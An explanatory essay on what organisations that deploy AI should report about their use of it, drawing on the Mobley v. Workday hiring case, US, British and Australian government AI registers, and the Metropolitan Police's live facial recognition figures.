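# What organisations that use AI should report about their use of it

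## Who deploys AI and what only they can report

Police forces use AI to look for wanted people in crowds, hospitals use it to read scans, and employers use it to sort job applications. Many of these organisations bought their system or switched it on inside software they already had, rather than building it themselves. Transparency rules for AI apply mostly to the companies that build the systems, which have to describe such things as training data, test results and known limits. There is much less agreement on what the organisations that use the systems should disclose about the tasks they give a system, how much they use it, how often their staff overrule it, and what goes wrong.

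An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is a deployer of that system, whether it built the system or bought it. An organisation that builds an AI model or system is a developer. (EU law has its own versions of both terms, and calls the company that markets a system its "provider".) One organisation can be both. *AI Developers and Deployers*, a briefing from the software trade group BSA, gives the example of a cybersecurity company that writes software to monitor network traffic and then runs it on its own platforms. Roles can also change after a sale. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), points out that a customer may fine-tune a model, meaning train it further for its own purposes, and so act as a developer of the resulting system. Whether a company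 is a developer, a deployer or both therefore depends on what it does with the particular system, not on whether it is a bank or a software firm.

### One bought hiring tool

Workday, an American software company, sells employers a system for handling job applications, with AI features that they can turn on. One compares a résumé with the job posting, another measures how well an application matches the opening, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing the company over these features, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. The case has produced an unusually clear record of who holds which facts.

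The developer knows how the features work, what data trained them and how they performed in tests. Workday has tested for bias, but the applicants cannot see the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Workday also knows which customers turned a feature on. HR Dive reported that in July 2025 a judge ordered the company to list the customers that had enabled HiredScore, an applicant recommendation tool it had acquired.

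Workday does not control the applicants' records. In the same order of May 2026, the court turned down a request for them because Workday's standard contract gives each customer ownership of its own content. As CDF Labor Law (2026) notes, a party to a US federal lawsuit has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". A vendor may well store such records on its own machines and still have no legal right to pass them on.

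The employer has the remaining facts. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted screening into five stages. Software extracts information from the CV and the job description, turns both into lists of numbers, scores how well they match, and ranks the applicants to make a shortlist. Someone in human resources then decides. So the employer knows what the job was, who applied, which low-ranked applicants the recruiter chose to advance, who was hired and who complained. BSA likewise includes oversight, outputs and complaints among the things a deployer is best placed to know.

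BSA and Workday have an interest in this division, since it moves responsibility towards the customer. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the small news site Bot Mutiny's summary of two court filings from November 2026, quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday is arguing this as a defendant, and the judge will not hear the motions until March 2027. But who made a decision is a separate question from who knows about it, since a vendor could share the blame for a rejection without ever learning of it.

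Employers also lack some information about the tools they use. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024) gives the example of an employer that may need to find out from the developer whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. If the tool is built on a third company's language model, the tool's maker may lack information too. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's compliance and software teams, warn that this lack of information carries down the supply chain until the HR department struggles to oversee the tool at all. No employer learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

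### Tasks, volumes, overrides and incidents

A deployer's report covers tasks, volumes, overrides and incidents. An invented employer, for example, would report that its tool ranks applicants for warehouse jobs but plays no part in promotions, and that it ranked 40,000 applications during the year. Under overrides, the employer would report that recruiters interviewed 900 people whom the tool had placed below the cut-off. Under incidents, it would report that a faulty update lowered the ranking of every applicant with a foreign degree for three weeks in March, and that 60 of them received rejections before anyone noticed.

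The unit of volume depends on the work, so a benefits office would count decisions, a hospital would count scans, and a driverless taxi company would count miles. An incident is an event in which the use of an AI system led to harm. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, as the faulty update would have been if a recruiter had caught it before any rejection went out.

Overrides are easy to confuse with reversals. An override is a staff member's rejection or change of an AI output before it takes effect, as when a recruiter moves an applicant up the list. A reversal undoes an AI-assisted decision after it took effect, usually on complaint or appeal, as when the employer reopens an application it had already turned down. The two counts depend on different people. Overrides happen only if staff look at the output and feel free to disagree with it, so a low count may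 mean that the tool ranks well or that the recruiters have stopped checking. Reversals happen only if the person affected finds out that something went wrong and has somewhere to take it. An employer that adds the two together conceals how many errors its own staff caught and how many reached an applicant. (Neither count means much without the volume to divide it by.)

### What governments could collect

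Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, look at the supply chain of language-based systems such as GPT-4 and Claude. They divide information about such a system in use into three kinds.

Integration and model usage information covers which applications and industries use a model and how heavily. Model hosts, which run a model and give others access to it, usually have this information. A host may be the model's developer, as with OpenAI, or a cloud company such as Microsoft, which offers models from the French company Mistral on its servers.

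Application usage information covers what people do with a product built on the model, such as the purpose of a request or the content of a conversation. The application's developer, such as the language-learning company Duolingo, usually holds this information. The host processes the same data, but its customers expect it not to look at what they contain.

Impact and incident information covers adverse events, near misses and wider effects on society. Stein and colleagues don't name a usual supplier of this information and think it is better gathered by observation, through incident reports, surveys of affected people and employment statistics. In an earlier essay, *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) also count the people an application affects, and the companies and public bodies that use it, which include most deployers, among those with relevant information.

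The 2024 paper suggests nine data points that governments could start requesting, each with its drawbacks. Four of them bear on deployers:

| Data point | Kind of information | What it could help with | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage by industry | Integration and model usage | Spotting over-reliance or market concentration in critical sectors | May reveal commercially sensitive gaps in the market |
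| Intended use of a request, such as CV screening | Application usage | Deciding which uses regulators should deal with first | The same commercial sensitivity |
| Anonymised chat logs, shared with consent | Application usage | Research on over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; people who know they are sharing skew the sample |
| Misuse statistics, such as declined requests and closed accounts | Incidents and impacts | Measuring the scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies gain a reason to detect less misuse; attackers learn from the figures |

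Deployers would also face the incentive in the last row, because an employer that has to publish its incidents has a reason not to look for them.

Stein and colleagues want governments to link the three kinds of information. For example, usage data might show that a few systems screen CVs for many companies. An applicant whom one of those systems marks down unfairly would then get the same treatment from one employer after another, a risk that no single employer's figures would reveal. However, their list of nine data points leaves out how often a person overrules the system. That is perhaps to be expected, since the list is addressed mainly to hosts and application developers, who often cannot tell what a recruiter does with a ranking.

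### Four audiences

A regulator can compare deployers and intervene. Stein and Dunlop suggest that regulators could identify very consequential uses, such as hiring, and require higher reliability for them. A regulator can also receive details that a company would not want its competitors to see, although Stein and colleagues caution that full confidentiality can set commercial interests against public safety.

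The developer can repair the product but needs to know which version failed and on what input. Reporting of this kind by the organisations that use a product is already implicit in British health service guidance. According to the NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies*, the developer of a medical device is legally responsible for keeping it safe after sale, and the organisation that adopts the device is responsible for helping.

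Totals are of little use to an affected person, who needs to know whether an AI system was used in their case and how to contest the result. NTIA observes that people may not know that an AI system is being used, which makes it harder for them to assert rights they already have. The Workday case shows how hard it is to tell from outside. Applicants gave evidence about 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday argues in its defence, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, that applicants reported the same outcomes from both groups, rejection or silence. This also means that an applicant cannot tell from a rejection whether software ranked them. Applicants would have learned more from the list of employers that had turned the features on, but HR Dive reported that in August 2025 a judge allowed Workday to give it to a third-party administrator,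 who would use it to check which applicants were eligible to join the case.

The public, including journalists, researchers and investors, cannot compel organisations to act, but it can put pressure on them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. The study matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings in which companies must tell American investors about material risks. When the company had provided the AI system, its filings had already named that type of risk in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% when it had only deployed the system. The test was lenient, since any mention of the general type of harm counted. Some of the gap may reflect which companies fall in each group, because five very large ones account for 76% of the incidents. Still,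 companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Disclosure for investors is also a poor substitute for disclosure to others, since the filings almost never covered harms to society at large, such as disinformation, probably because these seldom cost the company money.

### The case for asking developers alone

There is a reasonable case against asking deployers to report anything. They far outnumber developers, and Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. One report from the vendor would be far cheaper than thousands from its customers, many of which employ nobody who could write one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists cost, administrative burden and a shortage of qualified staff among the barriers to monitoring.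 Small employers would also learn little from their own figures. A firm that hires a dozen people a year cannot detect a bias that would be plain in its vendor's pooled data, and could not rewrite the software if it did. In its public consultation, NTIA heard similar arguments that developers make the critical early decisions, have privileged knowledge, and may be best placed to manage certain risks.

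Data from AI developers cannot show the outcomes of using their systems. Developers mostly test in controlled settings, and Rao and colleagues point out that such tests cannot account for the conditions of real use. After release, developers do not know how customers are using a model unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information back. Even measures designed to make developers more open do not cover the effects on people. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades the companies that build large general-purpose models, and its impact section assesses how open they are about which products depend on a model and whether consumers, businesses or governments use it. A developer could score full marks on that section without knowing whether anyone had lost a job interview because of its model.

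This reply is stronger for some parts of a report than for others. Software that ranks applications can also count them, so there is little reason to make a small employer do the counting. A vendor can see that a feature is on, though not always what the employer relies on it for. It may be able to log a recruiter's click on a low-ranked applicant, but it will miss the reason for the click, and it will miss the manager who ignores the list and telephones someone she knows. Its records are even less likely to show whether the employer hired the right person or wronged the one it turned away. The sensible arrangement that takes the least work is probably for vendors to do the counting and deployers to add what only they can know. Rao and colleagues list the division of reporting up and down the chain as an open question, and the *Mobley* order shows one practical difficulty. Under contracts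 like Workday's, the customer owns the data, so the vendor would need the customer's agreement to report on its behalf.

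## Government registers of AI uses in the United States, Britain and Australia

A register, or inventory, is a published list of an organisation's AI use cases. A use case is one AI system applied to one task. US federal agencies have had to compile inventories since an executive order of December 2020. Britain introduced a standard form for its public bodies in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government in 2025. Australia took a looser approach, in which each agency publishes a single statement about its use of AI. The organisations reporting in all three countries are deployers, so their reports show what deployers disclose when a government requires it.

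### How the US inventory works

President Trump signed the executive order in the last weeks of his first term, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022 through the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the detailed rules. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit their inventories by 22 December 2025 and post a public version, as a machine-readable spreadsheet, by 28 January 2026. They had to include systems they were still developing or buying, pilots, systems in operation, and systems retired since the previous inventory. The requirement covered both AI that agencies had built and AI they had bought, including AI built into other products. Agencies that were unsure whether to include a use were to list it.

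An entry has up to 32 fields. Of these, 23 cover basic facts, such as the problem the agency wants to solve, the system's outputs, the start date, the vendor, the data behind the model and whether personal information is involved. The other nine apply only to systems in full operation that the agency classes as high-impact. For these, the agency describes the potential effects and states whether it tested the system before deployment, completed an impact assessment and obtained an independent review. It also states whether it has monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, an appeals process, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. No field records how many times the agency used the system, or the number of overrides, complaints or errors.

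The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory, and other agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system. Basic and applied research is usually exempt too, unless the agency is developing an AI application for its own use or the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals. Agencies can also keep a use out of the public version on grounds such as those in US freedom of information law, but OMB forbids them from withholding a use to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, they have to publish the rest.

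OMB lists 20 everyday uses of AI in common office software, including sorting incoming email, drafting documents, transcribing meetings, generating code and unlocking a phone by face recognition. An agency certifies which of these it has and does not need to describe each one. OMB explains that AI has become so common in commercial software that individual entries would be impracticable, but that the law does not let agencies omit such uses entirely. A high-impact use still needs its own entry, even if it relies on off-the-shelf software.

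The shortcut has produced some of the few volume figures in the exercise. The Department of Energy (DOE) publishes estimated numbers of licences for its commercial tools. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also discloses licence counts for products such as transcription and scheduling software, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, but its facial recognition systems are not on that list. A licence count is only a rough measure of volume, because it shows how many people could use a tool rather than how much they use it, and DHS gives it for the software that carries the least risk.

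### What the total counts

The 2025 US federal inventory lists 3,611 use cases, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of those. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they belong to categories that the Office of Management and Budget presumes to be.

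Government Executive put the growth in reported uses since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69%. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different totals for 2024. Government Executive used 1,757, while the lower rate matches the 2,133 that FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives for the final 2024 inventory. The smaller total seems to come from an early version, since MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* reported just over 1,700 uses when OMB first released the list. Several departments were missing at that point, including Transportation and Education, and BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* noted that OMB would add them in 2025. The 69% figure is therefore better, because the 105% figure counts uses that departments filed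 late as growth.

Even the 69% figure partly reflects a change in what NASA reported rather than greater use of AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in one year, the second-highest total of any agency. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use. NASA had started to list research and development projects that it had previously left out, partly because reporting requirements had changed. Without NASA in either year, the government's growth falls to about 51%. The new entries also made science the most common category in the inventory, although many agencies left the category blank.

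NASA is an extreme case, but other agencies' totals depend on similar choices. The Department of Energy said its 2023 inventory grew sharply because the definition of research had been clarified, and its total fell the next year. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* listed 241 uses for 2024, 1,507% more than the year before, though the department's use of AI is unlikely to have grown that much. The department also merged entries when several of its offices used the same commercial tool for the same purpose. Brookings found that some other agencies, by contrast, had listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as AI uses, occasionally more than once.

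Many of the entries are not in regular operation. Where agencies gave a stage of development, Brookings found that nearly 60% of uses were pilots or had not yet begun, and FedScoop reported that agencies had retired about 9% of the total. That leaves perhaps a third in regular operation, and those vary widely in size. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the large federal agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. The inventory entry for a chatbot on that scale can be as short as the entry for a tool that one laboratory is trying out.

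The inventories have improved. Three years after the executive order, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that most of them were incomplete or inaccurate, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). OMB expanded its instructions for 2024 and published the combined data on the code-sharing site GitHub, which made it much easier to compare agencies. Comparing years is still difficult. A permanent identifier for each use would help, but several departments do not publish one, and OMB's instructions let agencies delete it from the public file.

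### The "principal basis" test

Whether a use is high-impact matters more than whether it is on the list, because the label brings obligations. In its memorandum of April 2025, OMB defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For these uses, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put in place seven minimum practices:

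- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- continuing monitoring
- training for the staff who operate the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- human review and appeals for people affected
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

An agency that missed the deadline had to safely stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work, but must publish a summary of the reasons.

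OMB also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who can receive benefits and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks that a use on the list does not meet the definition has to document this for the chief AI officer. Agencies used this exception for the 110 uses that they ruled out.

The Biden administration had two labels instead, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". They covered 351 uses in 2024, or 16.5% of the inventory, compared with 12.3% for high-impact uses in 2025. Much of that fall could be due to agencies adding low-risk entries, so Brookings matched more than 1,000 individual uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those with an old label, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Another eight became high-impact without having had an old label. The 32 downgraded uses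 include nine law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice, some of which help FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The true number of downgrades may be higher, because Brookings could not match uses that agencies had renamed.

It is unclear how much a decision must depend on an AI output before the output is "a principal basis" for it. OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The Biden-era rules already used the phrase "a principal basis", and Just Security argued in an analysis of an earlier DHS inventory that "a" principal basis need only be an important factor, not the predominant one. But DHS seemed to exclude many tools simply because a person reviewed the output.

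Two parts of DHS now apply the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) counts a use as high-impact only if the output is the principal basis for a decision. This excludes ELITE, a tool from the data analysis company Palantir that extracts addresses from records to help officers find people, because DHS says it produces only address data, which is not a principal basis for any significant decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has applied the label more broadly. Its *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* tool, which searches social media for security threats, is labelled high-impact even though CBP notes that the output is not the sole basis for any decision. At the Department of Justice, Brookings found that one office classified PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, while another office did not give that label to what appears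 to be the same tool.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thinks the test itself is flawed. She told FedScoop that high-impact AI usually informs a person who then makes the decision. In such cases it can be very hard to tell whether the AI was a principal basis for the decision, and officials who want to avoid the extra requirements can take advantage of the uncertainty. She thinks it is much easier to answer the question "Is it part of the decision-making process?"

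Friedler's question would bring in more systems. Software that puts a case file in order is arguably part of the process, and an agency could reasonably object to a full impact assessment for every such program. But OMB's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact already limits the problem. If agencies could not have ruled out uses on that list, they would have had 110 more high-impact uses in 2025, an increase of about a quarter, assuming they identified every use that fell on the list. That seems manageable for a government with more than 3,600 entries in its register.

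Figures on how often officers override a tool would also make the existing test easier to apply. If officers almost never depart from a tool's recommendations, it is hard to argue that the tool is a minor factor in their decisions. A low count could have other causes, but it would still be better evidence than the agency's own description of how its staff think, which is all the inventory provides.

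### Missing information about safeguards

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. This measure is strict, because a use was counted if even one answer was missing, and Brookings treated a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as in progress on a system already in use. The figure therefore does not show that 85% of the systems were untested.

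*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent online database, breaks down the answers for all 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported completed testing for 45 of them and testing in progress for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318. The missing answers make the problem look worse than it is, because agencies do not have to answer for systems not yet in full operation. But among the uses with answers, testing was in progress nearly twice as often as it was complete. The results for impact assessments were similar, with 37 complete and 91 in progress.

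Safeguards were also unfinished under the previous administration. The first version of the 2024 inventory contained 227 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, and OMB gave agencies an extra year to bring 206 uses into line with its requirements. In some ways, though, the 2024 inventory was more informative. Friedler pointed out that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described how it managed risks to veterans and that the 2025 version has less of this detail. She accepted that the department might be taking the same care as before without publishing it, and readers cannot tell from a blank field whether it is.

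### One high-impact entry

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE officers use to identify people by scanning their faces or fingerprints. The table summarises ICE's entry for the app in the inventory that DHS released in January 2026.

| Field | DHS's answer |
|---|---|
| Stage and classification | Deployed; high-impact; computer vision for law enforcement |
| Problem | Confirming identities in the field, where officers have limited information and several separate systems to consult |
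| Expected benefits | Faster identification and better organised identity information |
| Outputs | Possible matches with biographical details; text from identity documents |
| Start date | 20 May 2025 |
| Vendor | NEC, under contract to CBP and not to ICE |
| Security authorisation | Yes |
| Training and test data | ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models; CBP's own entry has the details |
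| Personal information | Yes |
| Demographic variables | None |
| Custom code | Yes |
| Pre-deployment testing | In progress |
| Impact assessment and independent review | In progress |
| Potential impacts | To follow from the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Protocols in development |
| Operator training | The same answer as for monitoring |
| Fail-safe, appeals and user feedback | In progress |

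The upper part of the entry is useful. Biometric Update described it as the first official confirmation that the app relies on technology from NEC, a Japanese electronics company. It also explains that ICE collects the face or fingerprint, CBP's systems look for a match, and the app displays the result. ICE uses the models without having tested them, so anyone who wants to know about them has to turn to CBP's entry.

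"None" under demographic variables means only that the agency does not explicitly feed variables such as race or sex into the model. A facial recognition system without such inputs can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others.

The answers about safeguards are much weaker. DHS described testing before deployment as still in progress, although officers had been using the app for eight months. The answer under operator training is about monitoring protocols and repeats a spelling mistake from the field above, which suggests that somebody copied it from there. According to the entry, ICE had not finished setting up a way for people to appeal.

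The volume and errors of Mobile Fortify became public by other routes. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit allege that DHS had used the app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025, as reported in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* drew on a CBP official's testimony about an immigration raid in which the app returned two different names for one detained woman, both wrong. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. One known case says nothing about how often the app is wrong, and without a count of rejected matches it is impossible to tell how often officers doubt it. (London's police, by contrast, publish figures on scans and false alerts from their live facial recognition cameras.)

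DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline for the minimum practices. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department filled in most of the missing information about high-impact uses but removed some other information. CBP downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard answers it had previously supplied. Although ICE's licence plate reader had been in operation since September 2025, the agency reclassified it as a pilot, which can exempt it from the minimum practices, and deleted its safeguard answers too.

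Other revisions showed that the January version had been wrong about basic facts. DHS had listed ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but the July inventory gives its start date as June 2025. ICE also retired Hurricane Score, a tool it had used since 2019 to score people on how likely they were to abscond while awaiting a decision in their immigration case. The public did not learn how many people had received a score in those seven years or how often officers had disregarded it.

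A second retirement shows why the lack of an incident field matters. ICE began using AI to screen job applicants' résumés in January 2026. That same month, NBC News reported that an error in an AI screening tool had sent ICE recruits to offices without training. FedScoop could not establish whether this was the tool listed in the inventory. ICE had retired the listed tool by July. An incident field could have shown whether the error and the retirement were connected.

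### The British standard

Britain's register covers fewer systems in more depth. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), public bodies complete a structured record for each tool, and the government publishes the records in one place. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* applies the standard mainly to tools that interact with the public, or that have a significant influence on decisions that directly or indirectly affect the public. Data in government's official blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives the example of tools that help public servants assess eligibility for benefits. An email sorter would normally fall outside the standard, but an American agency would have to certify it. "Significant influence" is also easier to meet than "a principal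 basis", and closer to the question that Friedler prefers.

Each record begins with a short summary in plain language. Further sections explain who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into a decision, what data it uses and what the risks are. The template has a free-text field for the frequency and scale of use, which the American form lacks. This is an advantage, although the answer describes use when the record was written and is not a regular count.

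The government introduced the standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory in 2025 for central departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies with some independence from ministers). Local councils and police forces have no such duty. The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March of that year, excluding tools in their associated public bodies. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reported in April 2026 that the government had kept this promise and that the register contained 125 records. The government could have kept the promise even if departments had overlooked some tools.

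The figure of 125 is better compared with the 445 high-impact American uses than with all 3,611 American entries, which include plans, pilots and retired systems of every kind. Even the 445 include systems not yet in full operation. Britain, too, faces some pressure to disclose less. The OECD article describes continuing work on how to balance openness with security, including the risk that published details could help an attacker.

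Whether the British records improve public trust is still uncertain. *Working in the open*, a progress report by the Government Digital Service (GDS), says that in March 2026 GDS analysed published records to see how well they increased public understanding and trust. It says the analysis provided insights for future reporting, but not whether trust had risen. Reading the records can show whether they are clear and complete, but GDS would also need evidence from people who had read them to find out whether they increase trust.

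### The Australian statements

Australia's transparency statements each cover a whole agency rather than a single AI system. The government announced the policy in 2024 and required the statements from February 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires each agency to explain how it is adopting and using AI, how the public may encounter or be affected by it, and what safeguards are in place. The agency must also give people a way to ask questions or report concerns. Writing one statement takes far less work than writing an entry for every use, but someone who wants to know about a particular decision may find only a general account of the agency's approach.

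Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, three researchers at the University of Sydney, searched government websites for agencies' AI transparency statements and assessed those they found against the standard. They published early results in October 2025 as *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*, and the full audit, *AI Transparency in Practice*, in February 2026. A summary from their research centre, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), reports that very few statements had the clear, direct link that the Digital Transformation Agency recommends. Some statements were detailed and informative, while others did not meet the standard.

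Weatherall and colleagues found no statement for 30 public bodies that seemed to fall under the policy. The Digital Transformation Agency replied that the policy did not cover them. Either side could be right, because no list specified which bodies had to publish. Without such a list, nobody can calculate a reliable compliance rate. The researchers recommended creating one, along with consequences for agencies that do not comply. They also wanted the standard revised, because an agency could formally meet it while telling the public very little.

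Their other main recommendation was to publish the statements in one place, and a central register has since followed. The register makes the statements easier to find but does not address what they contain. The channel for concerns could be a more useful source of evidence. If agencies published how many concerns they received and how many were justified, the statements would provide at least a partial count of what goes wrong.

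With small changes, the American form could collect similar figures. Agencies state whether they have an appeal process, and those that do should know how many people appealed and how many succeeded. Agencies that monitor a system should also know what problems they found. DHS and the Department of Energy have reported licence counts, so they can measure at least some of their use. The registers describe tasks well, but they report volumes only occasionally, and overrides and incidents hardly at all. The EU AI Act also provides for a public database of high-risk systems, and the EU will face the same choice between describing systems and counting what happens when people use them.

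## London police figures on live facial recognition

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, publishes many of the counts that government registers leave out. It publishes a row of figures for each deployment of live facial recognition, as well as an annual report. In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software immediately compares them with a list of people the police hope to find.

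### From watchlist to stop

Officers begin with a watchlist of faces. It includes suspects, people who failed to appear in court, and people who are not wanted for anything but must obey court-imposed conditions, as some registered sex offenders must. An alert for someone in the last group gives officers a chance to check on them. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026), officers create each list no more than 24 hours before using it and delete it straight afterwards.

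The force announces the date, time and place of each deployment in advance and puts up signs (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). The cameras usually sit on a van. The software scores how closely each passing face resembles the faces on the list, and a score above a set threshold produces an alert. A trained officer looks at the alert and decides whether to stop the person. If a face produces no alert, the system deletes its biometric data immediately.

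The table compares these steps with the columns in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which covers 6 January to 16 October.

| Step | In the public record | Not in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | Number of faces on the list | Who is on it and why |
| Scan | Estimated number of faces | Age, sex or ethnicity of the crowd |
| Comparison | Threshold for an alert (always 0.64) | People on the list whom the system missed |
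| Alert | True and false alerts, each either confirmed or unconfirmed | Ethnicity of the people flagged |
| Officer's check | No separate count | How many alerts officers rejected, and why |
| Outcome | Arrests, other outcomes, and alerts with no action | Length of stops; complaints |

The force describes its watchlists as "bespoke", but their sizes suggest that most of the list is the same wherever the van goes. On 6 January it used 16,843 faces in Ilford and 16,834 in Harrow, on the other side of London. By mid-October nearly every list had about 18,500. The sizes alone cannot prove that the lists overlap. Size also matters because a longer list gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it.

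The record also contains mistakes. The row for King's Cross on 16 May has three alerts and three arrests, but no true or false alerts. For Uxbridge on 1 October, the false-alert rate is a hundred times too low. Readers can correct the second mistake because the force publishes the raw counts next to the rate.

### Two false-alert rates

In the year to September 2025, the force deployed live facial recognition 203 times and scanned 3,147,436 faces. The system produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of which the force counted as false. Officers made 962 arrests.

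The force prefers to calculate its false-alert rate by dividing the 10 false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives 0.0003%, or about one in 315,000. This is the chance that someone walking past will set off a false alert. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 0.48%, or about one in 208. An officer who has just received an alert needs this second rate, because it is the chance that the alert is false.

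Both rates are correct, but the rate per alert also depends on where the force puts its cameras. Suppose it scanned 315,000 people at an event that nobody on the watchlist attended. It could expect about one false alert, so the rate per face would still be 0.0003%. But every alert would be false, so the rate per alert would be 100%. The 0.48% figure is low partly because many people on the watchlist walk through the places the force chooses.

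Ten false alerts are also too few to give a precise rate. If false alerts occur at random, a system that averages anywhere from about 5 to 18 a year could plausibly produce 10 in a particular year, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 0.9% of alerts. The count also depends on the dates chosen. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force's commissioner gives 12 false alerts for "last year", probably the calendar year 2025. That is a fifth more than the annual report's figure, although neither is wrong.

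The rows for 2026 add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 1,496 arrests. Seventeen alerts were false, which is 0.0004% of faces and 0.59% of alerts. The rise from 0.48% could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence that the system has become worse. But deployment records reported by the South East Londoner show that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, a fall too large to be due to chance.

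The 2026 record also lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, three times the number of false alerts. It does not define "unconfirmed", but the term most naturally means that officers never established who the person was. If so, some of those 50 alerts may have been false. If all of them were, false alerts would make up about 2.3% of the total, which is still low but four times the share calculated from the published count.

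### Eight of the ten

Eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The force said in its annual report that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant", according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025).

With a sample this small, eight out of ten is compatible with a long-run share of anywhere from about 44% to 97%. But whether the result is statistically significant also depends on the comparison group. A test of the whole operation should use the people who walked past the cameras, whose ethnic mix may differ from London's. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, found that more than half of the deployments in 2024 took place in areas with higher-than-average Black populations. The London Assembly gives three examples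 from her research, in Croydon, Haringey and Lewisham, where Black people make up 40%, 36% and 34% of residents.

Suppose that 40% of the people scanned were Black and that the system was equally likely to flag anyone by mistake. Eight or more of ten false alerts would then involve Black people only about 1% of the time, which most researchers would call statistically significant. If half of the people scanned were Black, the probability would be about 5%, which is borderline. The force's claim is therefore hard to accept unless the crowds were about half Black or it used a different comparison group. (Residents are only a rough guide, since many people in a shopping street live elsewhere.)

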